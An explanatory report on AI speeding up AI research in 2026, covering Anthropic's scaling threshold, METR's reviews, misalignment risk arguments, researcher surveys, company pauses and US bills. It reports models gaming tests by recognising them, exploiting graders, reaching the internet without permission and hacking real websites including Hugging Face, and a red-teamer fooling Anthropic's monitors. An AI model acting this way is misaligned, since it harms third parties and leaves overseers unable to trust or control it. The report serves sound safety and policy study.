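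A score that far below 85% is reasonable evidence that Model 2 could not replace the researchers. A score above 85% would be less conclusive, because diagnosing faults is only part of research, and someone had already diagnosed each of these faults. It is hard to tell how long the remaining gap will last. Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, but it was 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench. He guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give an internal model a full set of general skills. If he is right, progress in the abilities that matter most for self-improvement can fail to show up on a general index.

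Anthropic also asked its staff, and according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months, though senior researchers looked much harder to replace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products.

AI had changed other fields much less. One person in robotics estimated that it had sped up research by 10%, and people in biotechnology reported little effect because physical work still limited the speed of research. A single interview is weak evidence about a whole field, but it fits Chan and colleagues' expectation that laboratory experiments would slow AI's effect on other technology.

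### The early-warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's published set of rules on which safeguards its models require. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI":

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
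2. This is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning, not as evidence that the threat has arrived. Chan and colleagues start from a pace at which software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or about 2.7 times a year. At the threshold, which is twice that pace, efficiency would double 5.3 times a year, a gain of about 40-fold. Anthropic's worst case ranges from a thousandfold to a ten-billion-fold improvement in a year. If it refers to the same kind of gain, that would take between 10 and 33 doublings. The pace at the threshold would therefore have to rise by a further factor of just under two to reach the lower end of the range, and about six to reach the upper end.

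Anthropic plans to have four safeguards ready by the time its models cross the threshold. It wants to complete ambitious security projects that could stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and to have an internal team that is better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to finishing all of this. If he is right, its models may reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

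Anthropic also revised the threshold between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it had not technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the exact wording matters less than the judgment of the people applying it, which is a good reason to have outsiders check that judgment.

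### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Anthropic's public wording in August, "not yet by a factor of 2", was firmer than its private estimate, which allowed for a higher figure. According to Brinsa, METR had calculated 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, but under a fixed threshold it can determine whether a safeguard is required.

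In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already met it. Her view fits the first condition as she states it, because METR judged that Anthropic's progress from all causes was about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic's August report describes the threshold as a doubling attributable to automation. If AI alone must account for the doubling, the speedup falls short, because METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration gives a factor of about 1.7. METR also compared recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

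METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though it found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold at the time. Both can be true because a model can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and the danger from a faster pace comes mainly from later models.

Faster progress also makes any rating go out of date sooner. METR published its review 113 days after the date the August report covers. At twice the earlier pace, 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before. METR's *Updates* show that by then it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

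### A sound verdict with weak support

METR had been more critical in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

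METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of additional evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

The August report measures acceleration before full automation. But the kind of evidence that saved the February verdict is harder to get for Model 2, because the public cannot use that model. Even METR did not try the unreleased models during its autumn assessment. When companies keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, public experience can do less to correct the companies' mistakes.

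### Unable, unwilling or watched

METR also assessed the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Developers who call a model low-risk usually argue that at least one of these is missing, because the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, is not inclined to, or would be noticed in time to be stopped.

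In the misalignment part of its August report, Anthropic combines these arguments in a simple formula:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The company applies the formula separately to known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations, then adds the three results. Nobody can measure most of the terms, so the formula mainly helps organise judgments.

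Inability is the strongest argument for low risk while it lasts, because it holds whatever a model's goals are. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities because, in tests, they were bad at working through problems without writing down the steps, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. More capable models will probably be better at all three. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and tests can easily miss an ability to conceal.

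The argument from inclination depends more on interpretation. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown, but it is less confident in ruling out misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

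One of those situations might be when the model is not being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic studied the problem by training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. On one coding test, this model cheated significantly less when researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test rewarded honesty. The version without this training cheated at about the same rate under either description. The altered model still looked well behaved when there was no score or grader.

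Anthropic created this fault deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that its released models have it. It does show that a model can pass a test of its character because it recognizes the test. Mowshowitz adds that a clever model might avoid harmful actions only because they would fail, and start attempting them once they seemed likely to work. The good behaviour of weaker models would then be a poor guide to how stronger ones behave. Anthropic lists the possibility of a sudden change as models scale up among the limitations of its analysis.

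The third argument relies on monitoring. Claude models check much of Anthropic's internal AI use for deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid oversight. A second stage filters out false alarms, and people review about 50 of the remaining cases a week. In Anthropic's evaluations, this filter reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but for two kinds of case it also discarded most of the real problems.

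In early 2026, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring by working inside the company and acting as a misbehaving AI. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models do much of their planning in writing, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That conclusion would no longer hold if models learned to plan without writing anything down.

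Monitoring also works only where somebody has set it up properly. Until Anthropic searched its records after the events at OpenAI in July, nobody at the company had noticed that models in one evaluation had had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three cases, a model had hacked a real website.

The three arguments are less independent than they look. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If they failed independently, all three would fail once in a thousand cases. But suppose there is a 2% chance that a model can plan in ways nobody can read, which would defeat all three arguments. The chance that they all fail is then at least 2%, or twenty times as high. Anthropic accepts that if it is wrong about covert abilities, many of its other claims fail too.

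METR (2025) raised a similar concern a year earlier, in its review of Anthropic's first report of this kind. It warned that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the company's tests would not reveal. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that applies much less to Model 2.

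### Ratings that rise with each model

Anthropic's risk ratings have risen over time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Autonomy Threat Models* records that the risk for Mythos Preview in 2026 was rated very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August the rating rose to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

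Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz, who finds several of the arguments weak, leans towards "medium". He also doubts that the company defines these ratings strictly. Without strict definitions, two people could agree on the evidence and still choose different ratings, so the upward trend is more informative than any single rating.

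The outside check on this rating was also fairly limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. METR's reviewers of the automated-research section had much more private data, so their agreement with Anthropic is stronger evidence.

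### Other developers' models

The evidence on other companies' models is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. In its work across the four companies, METR expected that within months AI agents would be substantially more likely to be able to set up robust rogue deployments, meaning copies that run without permission and are hard to shut down. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities. Weaknesses in monitoring do not make a catastrophe likely if the models cannot exploit them, but they make the low risk rating depend more on the models' inability to do so.

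The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers general-purpose AI from all developers, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of human control but are improving in relevant areas. The report came out in February, so it cannot confirm the rating of models that Anthropic was using in July. Its experts disagree widely about later systems. According to ASIS International's summary, some consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

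None of these ratings rules out serious harm on a smaller scale. OpenAI's agents harmed a real company outside the test when they hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR's president, Chris Painter, later gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. It was still far from a catastrophe as these ratings use the term.

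## What AI researchers say in interviews and surveys

Anthropic and METR assessed models that existed in July 2026. Interviews and surveys of AI researchers have covered future systems, and many researchers are far more worried about those.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182, and those who agreed talked for 40 to 60 minutes on condition of anonymity. Seven of the 25 worked at companies building the most advanced models, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

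Of the 25 participants, seven had published on self-improving AI or closely related subjects, and eight came from relevant conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, some of them from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The sample was therefore not random. These participants have thought about the question more than most of their colleagues and are probably more worried, although the interviewers also looked for dissenters.

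| View | Interviewees out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would amplify the other risks of AI | 18 |
| AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control it | 17 |
| AI will progress gradually from coding assistant to autonomous researcher | 17 |
| Technical limits cast doubt on explosive growth | 16 |
| Having research ideas and carrying them out are separate skills | 15 |
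| Automated research could concentrate power | 6 |
| AI will not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

Since 20 people ranked automated research among the worst risks and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, at least 11 did both. A person can worry about automated research without expecting foom, because even a moderate speed-up is a problem if automated research amplifies every other danger.

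The doubters mostly pointed to compute, which eleven interviewees named as a possible limit, or to data, which five named. Many expected AI to have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than carrying them out. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, and the Princeton team's agents failed in a similar way a year later.

Some of the counts are rough. Field devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for several of the results. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies to increasingly keep research-capable models to themselves. But in the detailed results, only 20 people took a clear position, of whom ten expected this, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers.

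Interviewees also named milestones that would change their minds. One wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, which is roughly Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. Another wanted an AI to invent a new post-training approach and confirm that it worked on a model with 30 billion weights. The models in Epoch AI's test failed at a similar task.

The interviews also ended just before October 2025, when METR's measurement of Anthropic's acceleration begins, so some of these opinions have probably changed. Field wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (August 2026) that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

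### Company staff and academics

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. The four who had left the companies had mixed views.

One explanation is that company staff see progress first-hand. A former employee told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember that the objections raised two and four years earlier turned out to be false. Managers also encourage staff to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture where people reward criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

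Selection and money may also matter. Researchers who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that a company answering to investors has reason to exaggerate. Interviews cannot separate these explanations, because that would require following the same people as they changed jobs.

Company staff have better information about what their newest models can do, and METR's findings suggest that those who expected AI to speed up research soon were right. Their advantage is smaller in predicting whether this will lead to runaway self-improvement, because nobody has seen a fully automated research loop.

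### What larger surveys add

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries were asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not the main answer. But an open question like this records only what people put first, and someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still worry more about something it is doing now.

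AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers directly about an intelligence explosion. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents said an argument for one was at least about as likely as not to be broadly correct, little changed from 51% in 2016. Some respondents may have chosen "about even" because they had no settled view.

The wording of such surveys is controversial. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 edition. Some questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The answers can still be useful, but they are probabilities *given* such a machine, and people quoting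 them can easily forget that condition.

His refusal also illustrates non-response bias. If people who dislike the questions don't answer them, their opinions are missing from the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for the UCL one. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but both rates are low. If 55% of respondents hold some view, they make up about 8% of everyone invited when the response rate is 15%, and about 2% when it is 4%.

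Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Sandle concludes that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The result is striking for people who work in the field, but it combines those who would slow development with those who would stop it, and a researcher could want either for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

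### Low risk now, above 10% within a decade

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter adds that he judged current models low-risk.

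The two judgments are compatible if the risk rises over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year. The total over ten years is about 10%, and half of it falls in the tenth year. Someone who assessed only the first year's models would be right to call the risk low.

Hubinger's estimate is not unusually high among researchers who have spoken out. In the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance of smarter-than-human AI killing everyone at about 50%.

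These estimates are personal judgments, and no accepted model produces them. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of RSI. So the gap between 10% and 50% probably comes more from differences among the people than from the evidence. Conitzer's argument is also a reason to doubt confident claims that the risk is close to zero.

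### The argument for acting before a dangerous system exists

The reasoning behind this combined view runs roughly as follows. The steps come from several researchers, and Hubinger may not accept all of them.

1. Present models pose a low catastrophic risk mainly because they lack certain abilities, and those abilities are rising.
2. To drive a self-improvement loop, an AI has to be good at AI research, not at everything.
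3. Companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders see them.
4. Safeguards may take longer to build than the warning lasts.
5. The possible harm includes extinction, which nobody can put right afterwards.
6. So people should start building safeguards while the models still pose a low risk.

Anthropic's assessment of its own models relied heavily on what they could not do, so it will no longer hold if they gain those abilities. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher concedes that models need far more data than people do and learn only superficially once they are in use. Models have made coding much faster, but someone still has to interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale up and wait for large runs to finish. The researcher sees no clear trend to extrapolate for any of these limits, but expects rapid progress anyway, partly because models can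 now try a huge variety of ideas at small scale and apply advanced mathematics to training problems. This is a good reason not to assume that present limits will last, but it doesn't establish when they will be overcome.

The claim that research skill is enough goes back to Chalmers. The OpenAI researcher adds a reason to think AI could acquire that skill, which is that AI research is largely a matter of improving a few well-chosen measurements, and improving them has usually made models more powerful. One of the company researchers in the interviews likewise thought a model that was really good at coding would have most of the skill it needed. A startup founder disagreed, expecting models to get stuck wherever they were weak until their abilities became more even. The record of 2026 fits the founder's view better so far, since AI proved famous theorems but wrote papers that reviewers rejected.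 Research skill could also only start the self-improvement loop, and the resulting systems would need other abilities to threaten humanity.

Companies have a strong incentive to use their best models on their own research. Twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned scarce compute. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. But the founder pointed out that the companies have to raise enormous sums every year and need products to show investors. In practice, they have sold strong models while keeping stronger ones back. Outsiders therefore learn about progress late, and the same delay leaves them further behind as progress speeds up.

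The least certain part of the argument is whether safeguards would arrive in time. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress reaches ten times today's pace about 17 months after AI takes over all of AI R&D. A safeguard that took two years to build would arrive about seven months too late if work began on the day of full automation. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

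The timing looks better if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. The OpenAI researcher doubts that anyone can count on this, because he or she fears that models may soon slant their advice on alignment to suit their own preferences. This is a concern rather than a research finding, but a plan that depends on AI to make AI safe needs some way to check the advice.

Franzen, a technology journalist, rejects the claim about extinction. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other powerful AIs to fight back. The first argument is weak because models can already discuss ethics fluently, and OpenAI's agents still hacked into Hugging Face. The second is stronger, but it works only if no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one would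 in 2008.

The argument therefore supports starting work on safeguards early, especially those that take a long time to develop. It does not establish which safeguards to choose or how much to give up for them.

### Can a tiny chance of a vast harm justify anything?

If even a tiny chance of extinction outweighed every other concern, anyone could defend any policy by inventing a remote danger. Philosophers have long worried about such arguments.

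The usual reply is that these researchers do not think the chance is tiny. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year. The estimates also don't come only from people who have publicly expressed their fears. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The study concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate.

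The objection is strong against someone whose estimate is very small. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify spending some money on prevention but not reorganising an industry. Tiny probabilities dominate the decision only if you also count the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on counting future generations.

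Even a high probability does not automatically favour slowing down. Bostrom argued in 2026 that if superintelligence would cure fatal diseases, delaying it would also mean more deaths from them.

### Could anything refute the scenario?

Mild behaviour from today's models cannot refute foom, because its proponents expect that too. Ten safe years would also be only weak evidence against Hubinger's view, because he puts the chance of that outcome at up to 90%. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% would have put that chance at 99.9%, so if Hubinger's figure is 90%, ten safe years would shift the odds between the two views by only about a tenth.

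The claim about speed is easier to test. If AI did all the research at a leading company for two years and progress still slowed, the scenario would be wrong about AI of that kind. Earlier evidence against it would include measurements of r settling clearly below 1, or each new generation of models taking as long to produce as the last and bringing smaller gains.

Claims about the models' goals are harder to refute. The OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models increasingly recognise tests, so they will seem well aligned whether or not they are. If an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time, and a misaligned one that recognises the test passes 98% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence of alignment. The researcher is right about that, but it means that future good behaviour isn't evidence of misalignment either. Evidence about the models' goals has to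 come from the misbehaviour people have already seen, and from methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as studying its internal workings. Anyone who also dismissed good results from those methods would make the claim impossible to refute.

### Do company staff gain from the hype?

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company whose product might soon improve itself without limit sounds like a good investment, even if the product might also be dangerous.

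Coxon anticipated this charge. He wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and said that senior people often tone down their fears for the press. He had just given up his job. The interviewees were anonymous, so they had little to gain either. And 1,386 employees asked the US government to support tools for slowing their own industry, which would be an odd request if they only wanted to raise its share prices.

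Most of these people are probably sincere, but they could still be wrong, particularly if the companies attract people who already expected rapid progress. Academics have incentives too, because sounding credulous can damage a career. The best evidence is the kind outsiders can check, so Anthropic's redactions matter more than anyone's motives.

### What "self" means in self-improvement

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. People decide what a model should get better at, and they build the tests that measure whether it has improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review that Salvaggio quotes, describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Open-ended research often has no such signal. Running many agents does not necessarily help, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to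 converge on the same ideas.

This is weak as an objection to the name. The term already covers loops in which people do part of the work, and renaming those loops would not change the growth equations.

Salvaggio's argument is more serious as a claim about speed. If people have to design a new signal for every new kind of task, they limit how fast AI can improve. The review supports this, finding that training on a model's own output works where a computer can check the answer and gets worse where it can't, and that models that grade themselves learn to exploit the grader. Salvaggio does not call the problem impossible to solve, and a reliable AI reviewer of research would solve much of it.

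### Does foom distract from present harms?

Franzen worries much more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people than about AI acting on its own. Others object that the time legislatures spend on hypothetical superintelligence takes away from addressing the harm AI is already doing. The UCL result suggests that many researchers would also rank another concern above extinction.

The 18 interviewees who thought automated research would amplify other risks have a partial answer, because misuse is one of those risks. An AI that accelerates AI research would also give criminals and governments more powerful tools sooner. Some safeguards would help with both problems. For example, outside inspectors who can see what a company does with its unreleased models could discover a plan to abuse them or a research loop that was getting out of control. But a rule that applied only to fully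 automated AI research would not help people harmed this year by a chatbot or by a fraudster with a voice generator, and in such cases the two causes do compete for attention.

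## Pauses, speed limits and bans proposed in advance

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work, and members of Congress drafted bills that could limit how fast AI improves. None had become law by early December, so the companies' pauses and delays were voluntary.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October.

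OpenAI's eleven-day pause seems to have interrupted the self-improvement loop. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed both training and internal use of its most advanced systems, so its newest models were probably not helping to build their successors during the pause.

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Both slowdowns were responses to hacking or escape, not to the speed of research.

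OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the controls now in place. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has accessed the internet. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Thirty-five seconds would be fast enough even for a takeoff lasting hours, but that time starts when somebody gives the order, and the Hugging Face hack went unnoticed for days. The automatic stop removes that delay when a model reaches the internet. It would not be triggered by a model that stayed inside its test environment and made research ten times as fast, so OpenAI's managers would have to decide that progress was too fast.

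### Why a six-week delay might gain only days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies should slow down but not stop. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the work is not far enough along by January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

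Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The two men are measuring different things. One model will start training six weeks late, but Anthropic's existing models will go on writing code and running experiments in the meantime, and the January run can use whatever the researchers have discovered by then. At the starting pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, six weeks of research makes training about 24% more efficient, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been.

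What Anthropic loses is mainly the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose it would have made research 6% faster than the current model does. The loss is then

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress

This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, but it shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set it back by three weeks. Delaying one training run therefore slows progress only slightly when each model is a modest improvement on the last, and more when the improvement is large. A slight slowdown also does little harm to Anthropic's position in the race towards more capable AI, although the company may lose sales by releasing a product late.

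The estimate covers only the delayed start. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The staff moves could slow research more than the delay does, and they give the safety teams more people during the six weeks.

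### A wait before a new model joins the research

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

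Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how far each wait would push back two milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI R&D | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, so their AI is always somewhat out of date. At today's pace, a two-week-old model is hardly worse than a new one. If progress were ten times as fast, two weeks would bring as much progress as 20 weeks do now, and a 90-day wait would set researchers back by about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop more as progress accelerates, without anyone having to detect the acceleration first.

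The waiting period also sets a minimum generation time, which in Ord's analysis rules out a singularity. A 90-day wait would allow about four successive generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. If each generation doubled capability, the yearly gain would be 16-fold instead of 67 million-fold.

These benefits depend on what counts as a new model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by making many small updates or by improving the tools around an old model. Anthropic also enforces its own 14-day wait. Amodei's proposed law would give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access at each company, and they could check which models the researchers were using.

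*How to pace the US frontier*, a paper from the AI Futures Project, includes the option of a temporary ban on improving frontier models, even those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their compute for running existing models (inference). The group also favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI R&D.

Chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company had broken a speed limit. A compute cap that limited only the size of training runs would leave a company free to run automated researchers and their experiments. A cap on all R&D compute would restrict those too, though regulators might have to lower it as algorithms improved.

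### What Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

Governments first need to see what is happening inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest standardised reports on how much of the research AI contributes, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labor. Existing reporting laws either do not cover internal AI research adequately or do not specify what companies must report. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin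 and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

The second priority is to develop ways of steering and constraining the loop. A government could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or allow further development only with good monitoring. It could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down the rest of the site. Countries would also need tools to check that others were keeping to an agreement. These take time to develop, and Chan and colleagues want the work to start before any agreement exists.

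The think tank IFP proposes a similar "if-then" approach. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to shift compute and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards making further automation safer.

The third priority is adapting to whatever happens, with emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control, and better medical defences against biological attacks. Chan and colleagues also want legal limits on how governments use AI, and timely access to AI for citizens who want to expose abuses. These preparations would be useful even if nobody managed to slow the loop, but some legal and institutional safeguards take years to establish.

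### The bills in Congress

Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act has the most detailed provisions on self-improvement. Three House members published an outline of it on 19 November, in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Celeste Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer.

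Hashim and colleagues say the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release.

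Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval only before a company releases an advanced model, which may be too late to affect a self-improvement loop inside the company. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress, which meets in January 2027.

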